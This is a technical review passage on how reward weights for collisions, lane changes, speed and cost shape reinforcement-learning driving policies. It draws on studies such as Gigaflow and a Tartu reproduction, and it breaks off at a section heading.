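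The bottom row is also the only setting in the study where the CAVs drove too cautiously for their own task, with about four in 15 missing the exit. Average speed would hardly have revealed this, because it was 20.9 m/s with the heavy safety weight and 21.7 m/s with the light one.

In the appendix's other two settings, Gao and colleagues kept the conservative and aggressive weights but raised the reward share. At 0.7, the conservative mode had about seven collisions in 30 episodes, compared with five and two at 0.6. At 0.75, the aggressive mode had ten, compared with six and one. The share of exit-bound HDVs that managed to exit rose by only three to six percentage points.

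### Penalising unnecessary lane changes

Gao and colleagues changed several weights at a time. In *Enhancing Intelligent Vehicle Lane-Change Strategies Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2024) changed only the penalty for an unnecessary lane change, testing values of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Li counted a lane change as unnecessary if the car ahead was more than 85 m away. Eight automated vehicles shared a three-lane highway with ten human-driven ones. Li repeated the comparison at speed limits of 40, 60 and 80 m/s and calls these common highway limits, but 80 m/s is 288 km/h, which is far above typical limits.

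The highest penalty gave the highest average speed at limits of 40 and 80 and the lowest at 60. Li suggests that needless lane changes disrupt traffic at 40 and 80, while at 60 a heavy penalty makes vehicles too reluctant to change lanes, so some lanes fill up and others stay fairly empty. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. The differences could also be due to chance, since Li reports no repeat training runs. Li concludes that heavier penalties raise speed across the limits, but this contradicts the result at 60.

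The best penalty also depended on the measure. At the limit of 40, a penalty of 0.5 gave the highest speed, but 0.35 left the most vehicles at a safe distance from the car ahead. The best penalty for safe distance was also 0.35 at the limit of 60, but it was 0.5 at 80. Even with these penalties, only half the vehicles kept a safe distance at the limits of 40 and 60, and only 27.5% did at 80. Li gives no collision rates.

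The rewarded following distance changed along with the speed limit across the three cases. It was 30 to 35 m under the lowest limit and 80 to 85 m under the highest, but the threshold for an unnecessary lane change stayed at 85 m. Under the lowest limit, a car 60 m behind the next one could therefore change lanes unnecessarily without being penalized.

Needless lane changes can also have a cause that a penalty hides but doesn't remove. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a car would keep switching between two safe lanes because the rest of its reward gave it no reason to prefer either. The researchers addressed this by rewarding the car for being in the rightmost lane.

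### Effects that recur

The most consistent finding is that collisions increase when the weights favour speed or reaching the goal at the expense of safety. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compared seven fixed sets of weights for encounters between vehicles and pedestrians. The collision rate was 21.7% when most of the weight was on the goal and 23.5% when most was split between the goal and speed, compared with 12.1% when most was on safety and 11.2% when most was split between safety and speed. Agents also reached the goal more often when the weights favoured it.

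Drone racing shows the same trade-off between speed and safety. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the penalty for flying close to an opponent and tested four saved policies for each value, in races between four copies of the same policy. Drones trained with higher penalties flew more slowly but more safely. The researchers chose a value at which the drones completed over 89% of the race. The same coefficient also scaled the penalty for hitting another drone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two penalties.

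*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) separates the effect of a larger collision penalty from that of a reward term that acts before contact, in a task where a trained policy has to steer past pillars. The researchers raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs for each value. This changed the distance the policy kept from the pillars only partially and unreliably. Adding a reward term based on an artificial potential field, which acts before any contact, produced a safety margin in every run. The researchers tested only those two larger penalties and don't rule out that an even larger one would work. Still, the result agrees with the appendix of Gao and colleagues, where the terms that act before a crash appeared to account for most of the effect.

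Too much weight on safety can also make a policy fail at its task, as it did at the highway exit. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a single car to recover from a skid without hitting anything. The researchers varied one weight at a time and tested each policy in 100 episodes. With the original weights, the car succeeded 81.8% of the time. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, probably because the car became too conservative in mid-skid. Halving the weight on progress also lowered it, and halving the weight on the terms that steady the car lowered it the most. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) warns of a similar failure when a weight is too small, in which the car crawls or never moves.

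But a heavier collision penalty does not always have this drawback. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) compares three driving policies whose weights for collisions and for leaving the road were both 0.1, 0.5 or 3.0. As the weights increased, collisions fell from 4.4% to 0.5% and then to zero, while success rose from 95.6% to 99.5% and then to 99.8%. Each drive took place within a square area 64 m across, and each car's goal was the last position a real vehicle reached inside it. Crashes were by far the most common failure, so more careful cars succeeded more often. At a highway exit, a car can also fail by waiting, so a safety weight can be too high there.

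### Effects that depend on the algorithm or the traffic

One set of weights can produce both cautious and aggressive driving, depending on when training stops, so a designer might judge the same weights too cautious or too aggressive. *BXRL* (2026) followed a car on a simulated highway through a deliberately slow training run in which the collision penalty dominated the reward. During the first million steps, the car learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, it kept to that lane more consistently and its survival rate had reached 0.85. After that, it learned to speed up and collided more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the added collision penalties.

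Driving style also depends on how the learning method handles a crash. In *ReBound* (2026), when the car crashes during training, a separate policy drives it back to a position from which it can continue. One version treated the crash as an interruption and still credited the car with the reward it could expect afterwards. The collision penalty was therefore the only penalty for having to recover, and the car drove too aggressively. Another version, which used only part of the full method, had a lower collision rate than standard training, but the car settled on driving at 0.59 m/s.

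*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a related choice of whether cars drive on after a collision, are removed or stop where they are. If they drive on, a collision penalty can make the network's estimates of future reward too low, especially early in training, unless the cars also receive enough positive reward. The vehicles in Gao and colleagues' study apparently drove on, since with GQN every CAV in the aggressive, reward-leaning mode reached the exit despite six collisions. A vehicle that crashed received the penalty and lost some reward in that time step but could still reach its exit, so the same weights could produce different driving in a simulator that removes crashed cars.

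Even with the same reward, the collision rate can vary with the mix of traffic. After Ibork and colleagues removed the staging and urgency terms from their lane-advice system, 36.0% of the CAVs collided when CAVs made up 5% of traffic, compared with 26.3% when they made up 60%.

Collision rates are also a poor guide to driving style in heavy traffic. In the merging simulations of *CARGO* (2026), many episodes in heavy traffic ended with neither a collision nor a merge. The study's method merged in 31.0% of all heavy-traffic episodes, and the best competing method merged in 18.7%.

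In a multi-agent study, changing the reward weights usually also changes the traffic around each car. Gao and colleagues gave all 15 CAVs the new weights together, so each CAV may have driven differently because of its own new reward or because its neighbours had changed. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) uses a merging design that could separate these two effects. It varies a reward weight for the surrounding vehicles and keeps the merging car's own weight fixed, so any change in how that car drives comes from its neighbours.

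## Searching for weights

Setting weights by trial and error is slow because each trial can take hours of training. More systematic methods range from doing some arithmetic before the first run to training on hundreds of weightings at once. The methods that need more computation are worth using only after those that need less have failed.

### Putting the terms on a common scale

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that optimising weights alone often gains little, because agents may still favour reward terms with larger values. A simple remedy is to run any working policy for a few hundred drives and divide each term by its standard deviation across those drives.

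Dividing each reward term by its standard deviation works badly for collisions because they are rare. If one drive in 100 has a collision, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so each collision counts as 10 after the division. At one in 1,000, each counts as 32. If the software keeps updating the divisor, the penalty roughly triples as the policy improves from the first rate to the second. It is better to calculate the divisors once and to set the collision penalty from an acceptable break-even crash risk.

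Reward terms can differ greatly in size even when they are all expressed in money. In *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024) trained a simulated truck to choose its speed, following gap and lane over 2.2 km of highway. The reward function subtracted €50 an hour for the driver, €0.50 per kWh for electricity, and €1,000 for a collision, a near collision or leaving the road. It added €2.78 for arriving, which left a profit of €0.46 on an ideal drive. The trained truck drove at 2.4 m/s and arrived in 3.6% of tests. When the arrival reward was multiplied by 10, the truck arrived in 1% of tests. When it was multiplied by 36, the truck arrived in 98.8% and drove at 18.2 m/s.

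The researchers' explanation is that 46 cents is too weak a signal to learn from. The break-even formula suggests another reason. Standing still until time runs out costs about €7 in wages, so without discounting, setting out is worthwhile only if the risk of a €1,000 incident is below about 0.7%. A truck that is still learning will easily exceed that limit. Multiplying the arrival reward by 36 raises the limit to about 9.5%.

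Pathare and colleagues also tried dividing the wage and energy costs by the distance covered in each step. Averaged over five trained models, arrivals rose from 2.5% to 73.25%. This normalisation, as they call it, also changes the incentives. It divides the costs by 20 at 20 m/s but leaves them unchanged at 1 m/s, so slow driving is penalised much more heavily relative to fast driving.

### Tuning by hand

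A designer can't use total reward to judge whether a change of weights helped, because changing the weights also changes how the total is calculated. The designer has to compare outcomes such as missed exits, collisions and travel time.

In *Highway Merging Control Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Irshayyid (2024) trained a central controller to merge four automated vehicles into a line of ten before their lane ended. The last car in the line averaged 8.91 m/s when he rewarded only a quick finish and 8.87 m/s when he rewarded that car's speed directly. He then combined four reward terms in three ways.

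| Weights for time, speed, jerk and energy | Time to merge | Last car's speed | Average jerk | Maximum jerk | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 25.5 s | 7.75 m/s | 0.52 m/s³ | 3.01 m/s³ | 56.7 MJ |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 21.6 s | 8.90 m/s | 0.54 m/s³ | 2.60 m/s³ | 46.5 MJ |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 22.4 s | 7.97 m/s | 0.57 m/s³ | 3.35 m/s³ | 83.7 MJ |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as discomfort. The policy in the middle row beats the one in the bottom row on every measure, so it would probably have earned more even under the bottom row's weights, though the reward's use of squared jerk makes this uncertain. The problem is therefore probably in the training, and adjusting the bottom row's weights to fix it would be a mistake.

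Designers can catch such cases by scoring every saved policy under every set of weights they have tried. This adds little time, since a training run in Irshayyid's study took about ten hours and a test drive took 0.4 seconds.

### From missed exits to a revised weight

The results in this example of a tuning loop are invented. A car earns 10 points for reaching its exit, loses 5 for each lane change and loses 100 for a collision. Half the cars start one lane from the exit lane and half start two lanes away. The designer decides in advance to accept collisions in at most 0.3% of drives, trains three policies for each setting of the weights and tests them on 10,000 drives.

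| Round | Lane-change penalty | Collision penalty | Missed exits | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 188 | 6% | 0.2% |

After round 1, the designer finds that 80% of the cars that missed their exit had passed up a gap of at least 62 m, the safe distance calculated earlier for a car at 14 m/s. Heavy traffic therefore isn't the main cause of the missed exits. The designer then uses the same reward to score a simple scripted driver that takes the first safe gap. If it scored higher than the trained policy, the policy would need better training. It scores no higher, which suggests that the reward is the problem.

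Splitting the missed exits by starting lane shows which weight to change. Only 2% of cars that start one lane away miss their exit, compared with 34% of those that start two lanes away. The penalty for two lane changes is 10 points, which cancels the reward for taking the exit, so the designer cuts the lane-change penalty to 1.

In round 2 most cars make their exit, but collisions exceed the limit. The lower penalty has raised the break-even crash risk of a single lane change from 4.5% to 8.2%. The designer therefore raises the collision penalty to 188, which returns the break-even risk to (10 − 1)/(10 + 188), or 4.5%. After round 3, most of the remaining missed exits involve cars that never had a safe gap, so the designer stops.

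The loop takes nine training runs of ten hours each, or about 90 hours. It suits faults that may come from only one or two reward terms.

### Grid and Bayesian search

If several weights interact, a designer can test combinations of them on a grid. If the reward has four terms and one weight is fixed, trying five values for each of the other three makes 125 combinations. With three training runs per combination and ten hours per run, the full grid would take one machine 156 days.

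Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the score of untried weights and how uncertain each prediction is. For the next trial, it picks weights with a high predicted score or large uncertainty. *Improving Environment Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Autonomous Racing* (2023) used five initial trials and 14 search trials to search for training schedules rather than reward weights. A weight search of that size, again with three runs per trial, would take 24 days on one machine.

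Searching for weights takes far less computation with a conventional planner, which can use new weights immediately. *Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) considered an automated car meeting a human-driven one at an intersection. For each of 81 settings of the human driver's priorities, it searched for the best planner weights in up to 25 steps, with 100 simulations per step. The total of up to about 200,000 simulations would be impractical if every new set of weights needed hours of training. The study let each weight range from 0.01 to 100 and spaced its grid by equal ratios, which is sensible when the right order of magnitude is unknown.

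Both kinds of search need a score that stays fixed while the weights change, such as the fewest missed exits among policies that collide in under 0.3% of drives. A designer who can't yet write down such a score is better off comparing a set of policies.

### The Pareto front and its dents

Pathare (2026), in *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic*, gives the standard definition: one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. Take three policies for the same road:

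| Policy | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Travel time | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 60 s | w + 60 |
| Middle | 6 | 52 s | 6w + 52 |
| Aggressive | 9 | 40 s | 9w + 40 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, since each faster policy has more collisions. The last column adds travel time to the number of collisions multiplied by a weight w, and the best policy has the lowest total. The middle policy beats the cautious one only if w is below 1.6 and the aggressive one only if w is above 4, so no weight makes it the best of the three. As w rises past 2.5, the best policy changes from the aggressive one to the cautious one.

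On a graph of collisions against travel time, a straight line from the aggressive policy to the cautious one passes through 47.5 seconds at six collisions. The middle policy also has six collisions but takes 52 seconds, so it lies behind the line. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight edge towards the front until it touches a policy. The edge always reaches one of the other two policies first, so no weight selects the middle one. If the middle policy took 45 seconds, it would be the best choice for any w between 1.67 and 3.

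A designer could do better on average than the middle policy by mixing the other two. If five-eighths of a fleet drove aggressively and the rest cautiously, the fleet would have the same six collisions per 1,000 trips as the middle policy, with a shorter average time of 47.5 seconds. But the aggressive cars, which make up most of the fleet, would have nine collisions per 1,000 trips. If every car has to stay below seven, the mixture is unacceptable and the middle policy is the fastest one allowed.

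A threshold such as "at most seven collisions per 1,000 trips, then the shortest time" selects the middle policy directly. Ranking the objectives strictly, with collisions first, selects the cautious one, because travel time then only breaks ties. Applying a threshold to finished policies takes no further training, but training a policy to meet the threshold requires a constraint, often enforced by a multiplier that grows while the policy exceeds the limit.

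### Three separate rewards for a truck

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate and looks for many policies along the Pareto front. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) applies it to a truck on a 3 km highway. The three rewards, all in euros, are for safety (4.41 for arriving, −1,000 for a collision), driver cost and energy cost.

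The researchers trained one network that takes the weights as an input. Before each round of 10,000 steps, the software estimated which weighting left the existing policies furthest short of the best achievable result, then trained the network on that weighting. After 100 rounds, the researchers tested 500 weightings on five drives each and discarded any policy that collided or that another policy beat on the two costs. This left 19 policies for an empty road, 22 for medium traffic and 17 for heavy traffic.

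In medium traffic, 11 of the 22 arrived on every drive. From the slowest to the fastest of these, average speed rose from 19.4 to 22.1 m/s, driver cost fell from €2.15 to €1.85, and energy cost rose from €1.78 to €2.16. The total cost stayed between €3.90 and €4.02, so the exact weights among these 11 would make little difference to the truck owner's costs.

The other 11 policies completed between 0% and 60% of their drives, and the slowest averaged 1.4 m/s. They are on the Pareto front because driving very slowly saves energy. A designer therefore has to set a minimum arrival rate before comparing costs.

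On the empty road, the front had no policies between 1.8 and 19.0 m/s because of the time limit. A truck averaging less than 15 m/s runs out of time and incurs the full driver cost, so slowing to a crawl saves energy without adding to that cost. A small change in the weights could therefore turn a normal truck into one that barely moves.

The front is less informative about safety. A policy that crashes on 10% of drives has a 59% chance of completing five without a crash, so some risky policies may have passed. A separate filter also blocked lane changes without enough room.

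The multi-objective method took about 30 hours for 750,000 steps, which suggests 40 hours for the full million. In the 2024 truck study, a million steps with a single weighting took about four hours. The computers and simulations differed, but on these figures the multi-objective method starts to save time at about ten weightings.

### Rewards that change during training or with the situation

Some designers introduce the terms of a reward in stages. In their 2024 study, Pathare and colleagues first trained the truck on incidents and driver cost, then added energy cost, and finally added the reward for arriving. When they added energy cost, the average speed fell from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s. After the final stage, the truck arrived in 7.2% of tests, against 2.5% without stages. When they divided costs by distance, it arrived in 73.5% of tests with stages and 73.3% without, so staging made no real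 difference. The study doesn't test the suggestion by Knox and colleagues to raise the collision penalty gradually, because the full €1,000 penalty applied from the start.

Weights can also depend on the situation. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) used Bayesian optimisation to find Pareto-optimal sets of weights for a conventional planner, then trained an agent to switch between them as the driving task changed. They restricted the agent to these sets because an agent that learns weights from scratch may try unsafe ones.

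A third approach is to reward changes in the vehicle's situation. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms*, simulated a four-lane road 250 m long, on which each vehicle had to reach the correct lane for going straight or turning. The vehicles made ten decisions a second. In a tenth of a second a car's position hardly changes, so a reward for position is almost the same whatever the car does, and noise can hide the difference. The researchers defined a position score

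f = exp(−(l − x)² / 2σ²) / (ζn + 1)

where l − x is the distance to the end of the road, n is the number of lanes between the car and its target lane, and σ and ζ set how quickly the score falls with distance. The reward is the rate at which f rises as the car moves. Over a whole drive it depends roughly on the change in f from start to finish, much like the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, so a car gains nothing by lingering in the correct lane.

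The researchers compared this reward with the usual weighted sum of speed, intention, collisions and lane changes, and with a version that subtracts the average reward. They used three learning algorithms: QMIX, which combines the vehicles' Q-values into a team value; MAPPO, an actor-critic method; and MADQN, in which each vehicle learns its own Q-values. The table gives the share of CAVs that reached their targets, as a range across traffic with four different proportions of CAVs.

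| Algorithm | Usual weighted sum | Average subtracted | Differentiated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 34–49% | 61–74% | 89–97% |
| MAPPO | 23–36% | 28–42% | 56–72% |
| MADQN | 22–36% | 37–46% | 40–56% |

With QMIX, the average smallest gap between vehicles was also 32 to 54 m, much larger than the 1 to 7 m for the usual sum. With MADQN and only CAVs on the road, however, subtracting the average did better than the differentiated reward (46% against 40%). Han and colleagues warn that their method can make rewards more variable for algorithms that learn Q-values.

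The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding change, because the new reward also drops the lane-change penalty and adds points for accelerating or holding a high speed. Its published weights seem to encourage reckless driving. The position term has a weight of 1,000, so if every CAV's score rises from near 0 to 1, the term adds about 10,000 points over a drive, while a collision subtracts only 5 for each vehicle involved. The large gaps between vehicles suggest that they drove carefully anyway, but the study doesn't report collision rates.

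### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded driving. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes an early success by Abbeel and Ng, who reproduced several driving styles in a highway simulation in 2004. The review identifies the method's main problem as the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate stress.

If people choose the cautious policy from the three above, any w above 2.5 explains their choice, including 3 and 300. On another road, they might choose between one collision per 1,000 trips at 60 seconds and two at 40 seconds. There, a weight of 3 favours the faster option and a weight of 300 favours the safer one.

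*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) trains a model of human drivers adversarially. One network learns to distinguish recorded driving from the policy's driving, and the policy earns more reward the more human its driving looks to that network. The method assumes that people choose high-reward actions exponentially more often than low-reward ones, so how often they take their second choice indicates how strongly they prefer the first. But recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so it is a poor guide to how large a collision penalty should be.

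People can also compare two drives and choose the better one. A reward model learns to score the preferred drive higher, so no one has to assign a number to a collision or a missed exit. Gen-Drive, a system described in the 2025 survey, trains such a model on comparisons made with the help of a vision-language model, then uses the reward model to fine-tune a driving policy. *AED* (2025) uses preferences to guide a language model that writes rewards for traffic with several agents, to expose failures in a driving policy. The reward there also has to account for who caused a crash, or an agent could earn reward by ramming the car under test.

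Figures for lane changing are hard to find for either approach. Both make most sense when the designer wants a human driving style that they can recognise but can't specify.

### Rewards from language models

*DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, a system in which a language model writes reward functions as Python code. Revolve scores them on driving that people have annotated, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps the best. The code may be invalid or may fit only the examples used to score it. A version that labels its own driving can also reinforce its own biases.

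Alternatively, a language model can score each action during training. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tried this with a single car on a simulated highway and at a merge. The model saw the car's speed and its time to collision in its own lane, before and after each action, and gave a score s from 0 to 1 (after rescaling). Its instructions were to avoid collisions first and to keep to about 30 m/s when safe. The researchers combined s with the simulator's reward R in three ways and tested two small models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. These are the highway results after 50,000 training steps, over 100 drives each:

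| Reward | Qwen: drives without a collision | Qwen: average speed | Gemma: drives without a collision | Gemma: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added: R + s | 91% | 23.2 m/s | 95% | 22.3 m/s |
| Averaged: (R + s)/2 | 57% | 27.8 m/s | 99% | 22.6 m/s |
| Centred: R + s − 0.5, rescaled to 0–1 | 80% | 27.0 m/s | 97% | 22.2 m/s |

Without a language model, the car avoided collisions on 89% of drives and averaged 26.8 m/s. As published, the three combinations are the same reward apart from scale, although Anvar and colleagues treat them as different ways of balancing the two signals. Rescaling R + s − 0.5 to run from 0 to 1 gives (R + s)/2, and the first formula is twice that. All three therefore have the same best policy, and the difference between 57% and 80% must come from chance in training or a detail missing from the formulas.

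The difference between the language models is more consistent. Gemma's scores led to slower driving than Qwen's under all three formulas, and usually to fewer collisions. With the averaged reward, 98% of drives at the merge were collision-free using Gemma's scores, compared with 54% using Qwen's.

The researchers found a bias towards caution despite the instruction to keep up speed. The simulator may make cautious driving look safer than it is, because faster traffic pulls away from a slow car and leaves fewer cars nearby for it to hit. The scoring model also received no information about the neighbouring lanes, so it couldn't detect whether a lane change had cut off another car.

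## Training one policy for many weight settings

A new set of weights normally requires a new training run. Reward conditioning avoids this by training one network on many sets of weights and giving it the current set as an input. Killing and colleagues used it for their cooperation parameter, and Pathare and colleagues for their truck's costs. The procedure has four steps:

1. At the start of each episode, the software draws a random set of weights for every vehicle.
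2. At each time step, the network receives the vehicle's weights along with its observations.
3. The simulator calculates the vehicle's reward with those same weights.
4. After training, the designer picks one set of weights and keeps it fixed while the car drives.

With the reward weights as an input, the network can learn to enter a tight gap when the collision weight is low and to wait when it is high. Without them, the same crash might reduce a car's reward by 0.2 points in one episode and 3 in the next, and the input wouldn't indicate which penalty applied. The network would then learn a single driving style that suits the average weights.

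Random weights also put different kinds of drivers on the simulated road. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other vehicles, so with one fixed set of weights a car would meet only drivers like itself. With random weights, it meets some that force their way in and others that hang back. It can't see their weights, so it has to respond to how they move.

Training covers only a sample of the possible settings, and the network has to interpolate between them. This works best where the right behaviour changes gradually with the weights, but sometimes the behaviour jumps, as when Pathare and colleagues' truck went from normal speed to a crawl. A network tends to smooth out such a jump, so settings close to it may produce driving that suits neither side. Training never corrects the network's output outside the sampled range, so a collision weight of 6 may not necessarily make a car safer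 if training only covered 0 to 3. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses one such network to supply aggressive, normal and cautious traffic for a benchmark, and claims matching behaviour only inside the sampled range.

### Gigaflow

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple system that trained one reward-conditioned policy to drive every vehicle in simulated towns. It ran 38,400 copies of the simulation, each with up to 150 vehicles. The vehicles covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the published price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

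Each vehicle earns 1 point for every waypoint and for its final goal, whatever its weights. In a collision it loses

α + 0.1 × speed in m/s

where the software draws α evenly from 0 to 3. The weight for leaving the road also runs from 0 to 3, the weight for crossing a red light from 0 to 1, and the weight for harsh braking, acceleration or steering from 0 to 0.1. In all, the policy receives 12 such settings, including how close the car must come to its goal.

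At 14 m/s, the penalty for a crash is 1.4 points for the most reckless driver and 4.4 for the most careful one. By the break-even formula, if a risky move were the only way to reach a goal, the reckless driver would accept a crash risk of up to 42% and the careful one up to 19%. If a ten-second wait would remove the danger, these limits fall to 1.4% and 0.6%, because the discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step and a goal reached ten seconds later keeps 97% of its value. The researchers limited red lights to ten seconds during training because a longer wait could have made running the light worthwhile.

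Two other changes made the traffic harder to predict. Up to 5% of vehicles occasionally failed to see others, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments.

For their main safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision and off-road weights to 3 and the red-light weight to 1. The vehicles averaged 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road. For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. Every vehicle had the same careful setting, so the result doesn't show how a careful car fares among aggressive ones. The cars also made decisions 15 times a second, compared with about three times in training, and treated themselves as slightly larger than they were.

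The policy also did well among other kinds of traffic. In 44,097 short scenarios that began from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, or 0.4%. The researchers reviewed these themselves and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, either a rule-based vehicle hit the policy's car and the collision was unavoidable, or the scenario began with a collision already under way. In a second set of 1,118 scenarios, the policy had 15 collisions, and the researchers attributed none to it.

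To find which settings changed the driving most, they drew 200 random sets of values and tested each in various scenarios. They grouped the resulting paths, looked for the setting that best explained the groups, fixed it and repeated the search. The top six were the preferred position within the lane, the required closeness to the goal, lane centring, comfort, and two settings for alignment with the lane. The collision weight was not among them, perhaps because a car had nothing to gain by risking a crash in most of the scenarios.

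Two of the six directly concern lane changing. With a high enough weight on lane centring, the car stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have brought more progress. It changed lanes when it had to come closer to its goal. Gigaflow has no lane-change penalty, but lane centring can also discourage lane changes, so a designer looking for the cause of missed exits should check that weight as well.

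Reluctance to merge can also disappear with more training. In one test, an obstruction on a highway forced several lanes into one. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After ten billion, cars from the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all of them did so reliably.

Gigaflow's evidence comes from town driving, with a top speed of 20 m/s in the safety test. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) points out that small control errors can have larger consequences at highway speeds.

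### An attempt to reproduce it in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. Their two networks, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets, are each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and Deep Sets on 630 years.

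Their collision term is

R = −C(1 + 0.1v)

where v is the speed in m/s and C comes from an even draw between 0 and 1. In Gigaflow the speed part applies to everyone, but here C multiplies it, so a driver with C = 0 loses nothing in a crash at any speed.

| Term | Gigaflow: training range | Gigaflow: safety test | Tartu: training range | Tartu: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint reward | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
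| Collision weight | 0–3 | 3 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Off-road weight | 0–3 | 3 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Red-light weight | 0–1 | 1 | 0–1 | 1 |
| Discomfort weight | 0–0.1 | 0.05 | 0–0.01 | 0.01 |

At 14 m/s, the highest Tartu weight gives a crash a penalty of 2.4 points, equal to the reward for 9.6 waypoints. Gigaflow's highest penalty equals the reward for 4.4 waypoints. Too small a collision penalty is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker results in Tartu.

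The weight C also determines whether a vehicle keeps driving after a crash. A vehicle with C below 0.5 drives on and can keep collecting rewards, while the simulator removes one with C of 0.5 or more. In a crash at 14 m/s, a driver with C = 0.49 loses about 1.18 points. A driver with C = 0.51 loses 1.22 points plus all the reward still ahead, which can be 2 points for the eight waypoints of a full route. A tiny change in the weight can thus almost triple the loss from a crash, and a network may smooth out this jump.

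For testing, Sisask and colleagues set all the reward weights to the highest values used in training. The table shows results on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score runs from 0 to 100.

| Routes | Driving score: Gigaflow | Transformer | Deep Sets | Vehicle-collision rate: Gigaflow | Transformer | Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
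| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The Transformer scored far below Gigaflow, although it did not collide much more often. It lost most of its points by crossing red lights, ignoring stop signs and failing to finish routes. Part of the gap comes from a difference in rules. If the light turns red after a car has crossed the stop line but before it has fully entered the intersection, CARLA counts a violation and the Tartu simulator does not. The researchers reviewed 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and estimated that 84% were of this kind. In the recorded-traffic scenarios, however, the Transformer collided 2.2% of the time, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

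Its lane changes before turns were mostly successful. In 128 scenarios built so that the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. But it changed lanes just one to three seconds before left turns, which would leave little time to wait for another gap in heavy traffic. Before right turns, it usually changed lanes almost immediately.

### Whether changed weights changed the driving

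A network can learn to ignore an input, so randomising the reward weights doesn't guarantee varied driving. Sisask and colleagues therefore compared each vehicle's reward weights with its behaviour during the last tenth of the Transformer's training.

Vehicles with low off-road weights left the road more often. The frequency did not visibly change across the top three-quarters of the range, above a weight of 0.25.

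Collisions were clearly more frequent when a vehicle's collision weight was at the bottom of its range, below 0.1. Weights were drawn evenly, so both were below 0.1 in 1% of pairs and at least one was in 19%. In collisions, these shares were 8% and 49%. Collisions were therefore about 13 times as frequent when both weights were below 0.1 as when neither was, and between three and four times as frequent when only one was.

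Some of this difference may come from the removal rule. A low-weight vehicle can crash, drive on and crash again in the same episode, while a vehicle with a weight of 0.5 or more can crash only once. The figures also come from a single training run. Still, they support the researchers' conclusion that the weights produced different driving styles. When one vehicle had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. The researchers attribute this to one driver's limited ability to prevent a collision.

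### Why maximum penalties did not make the car safe

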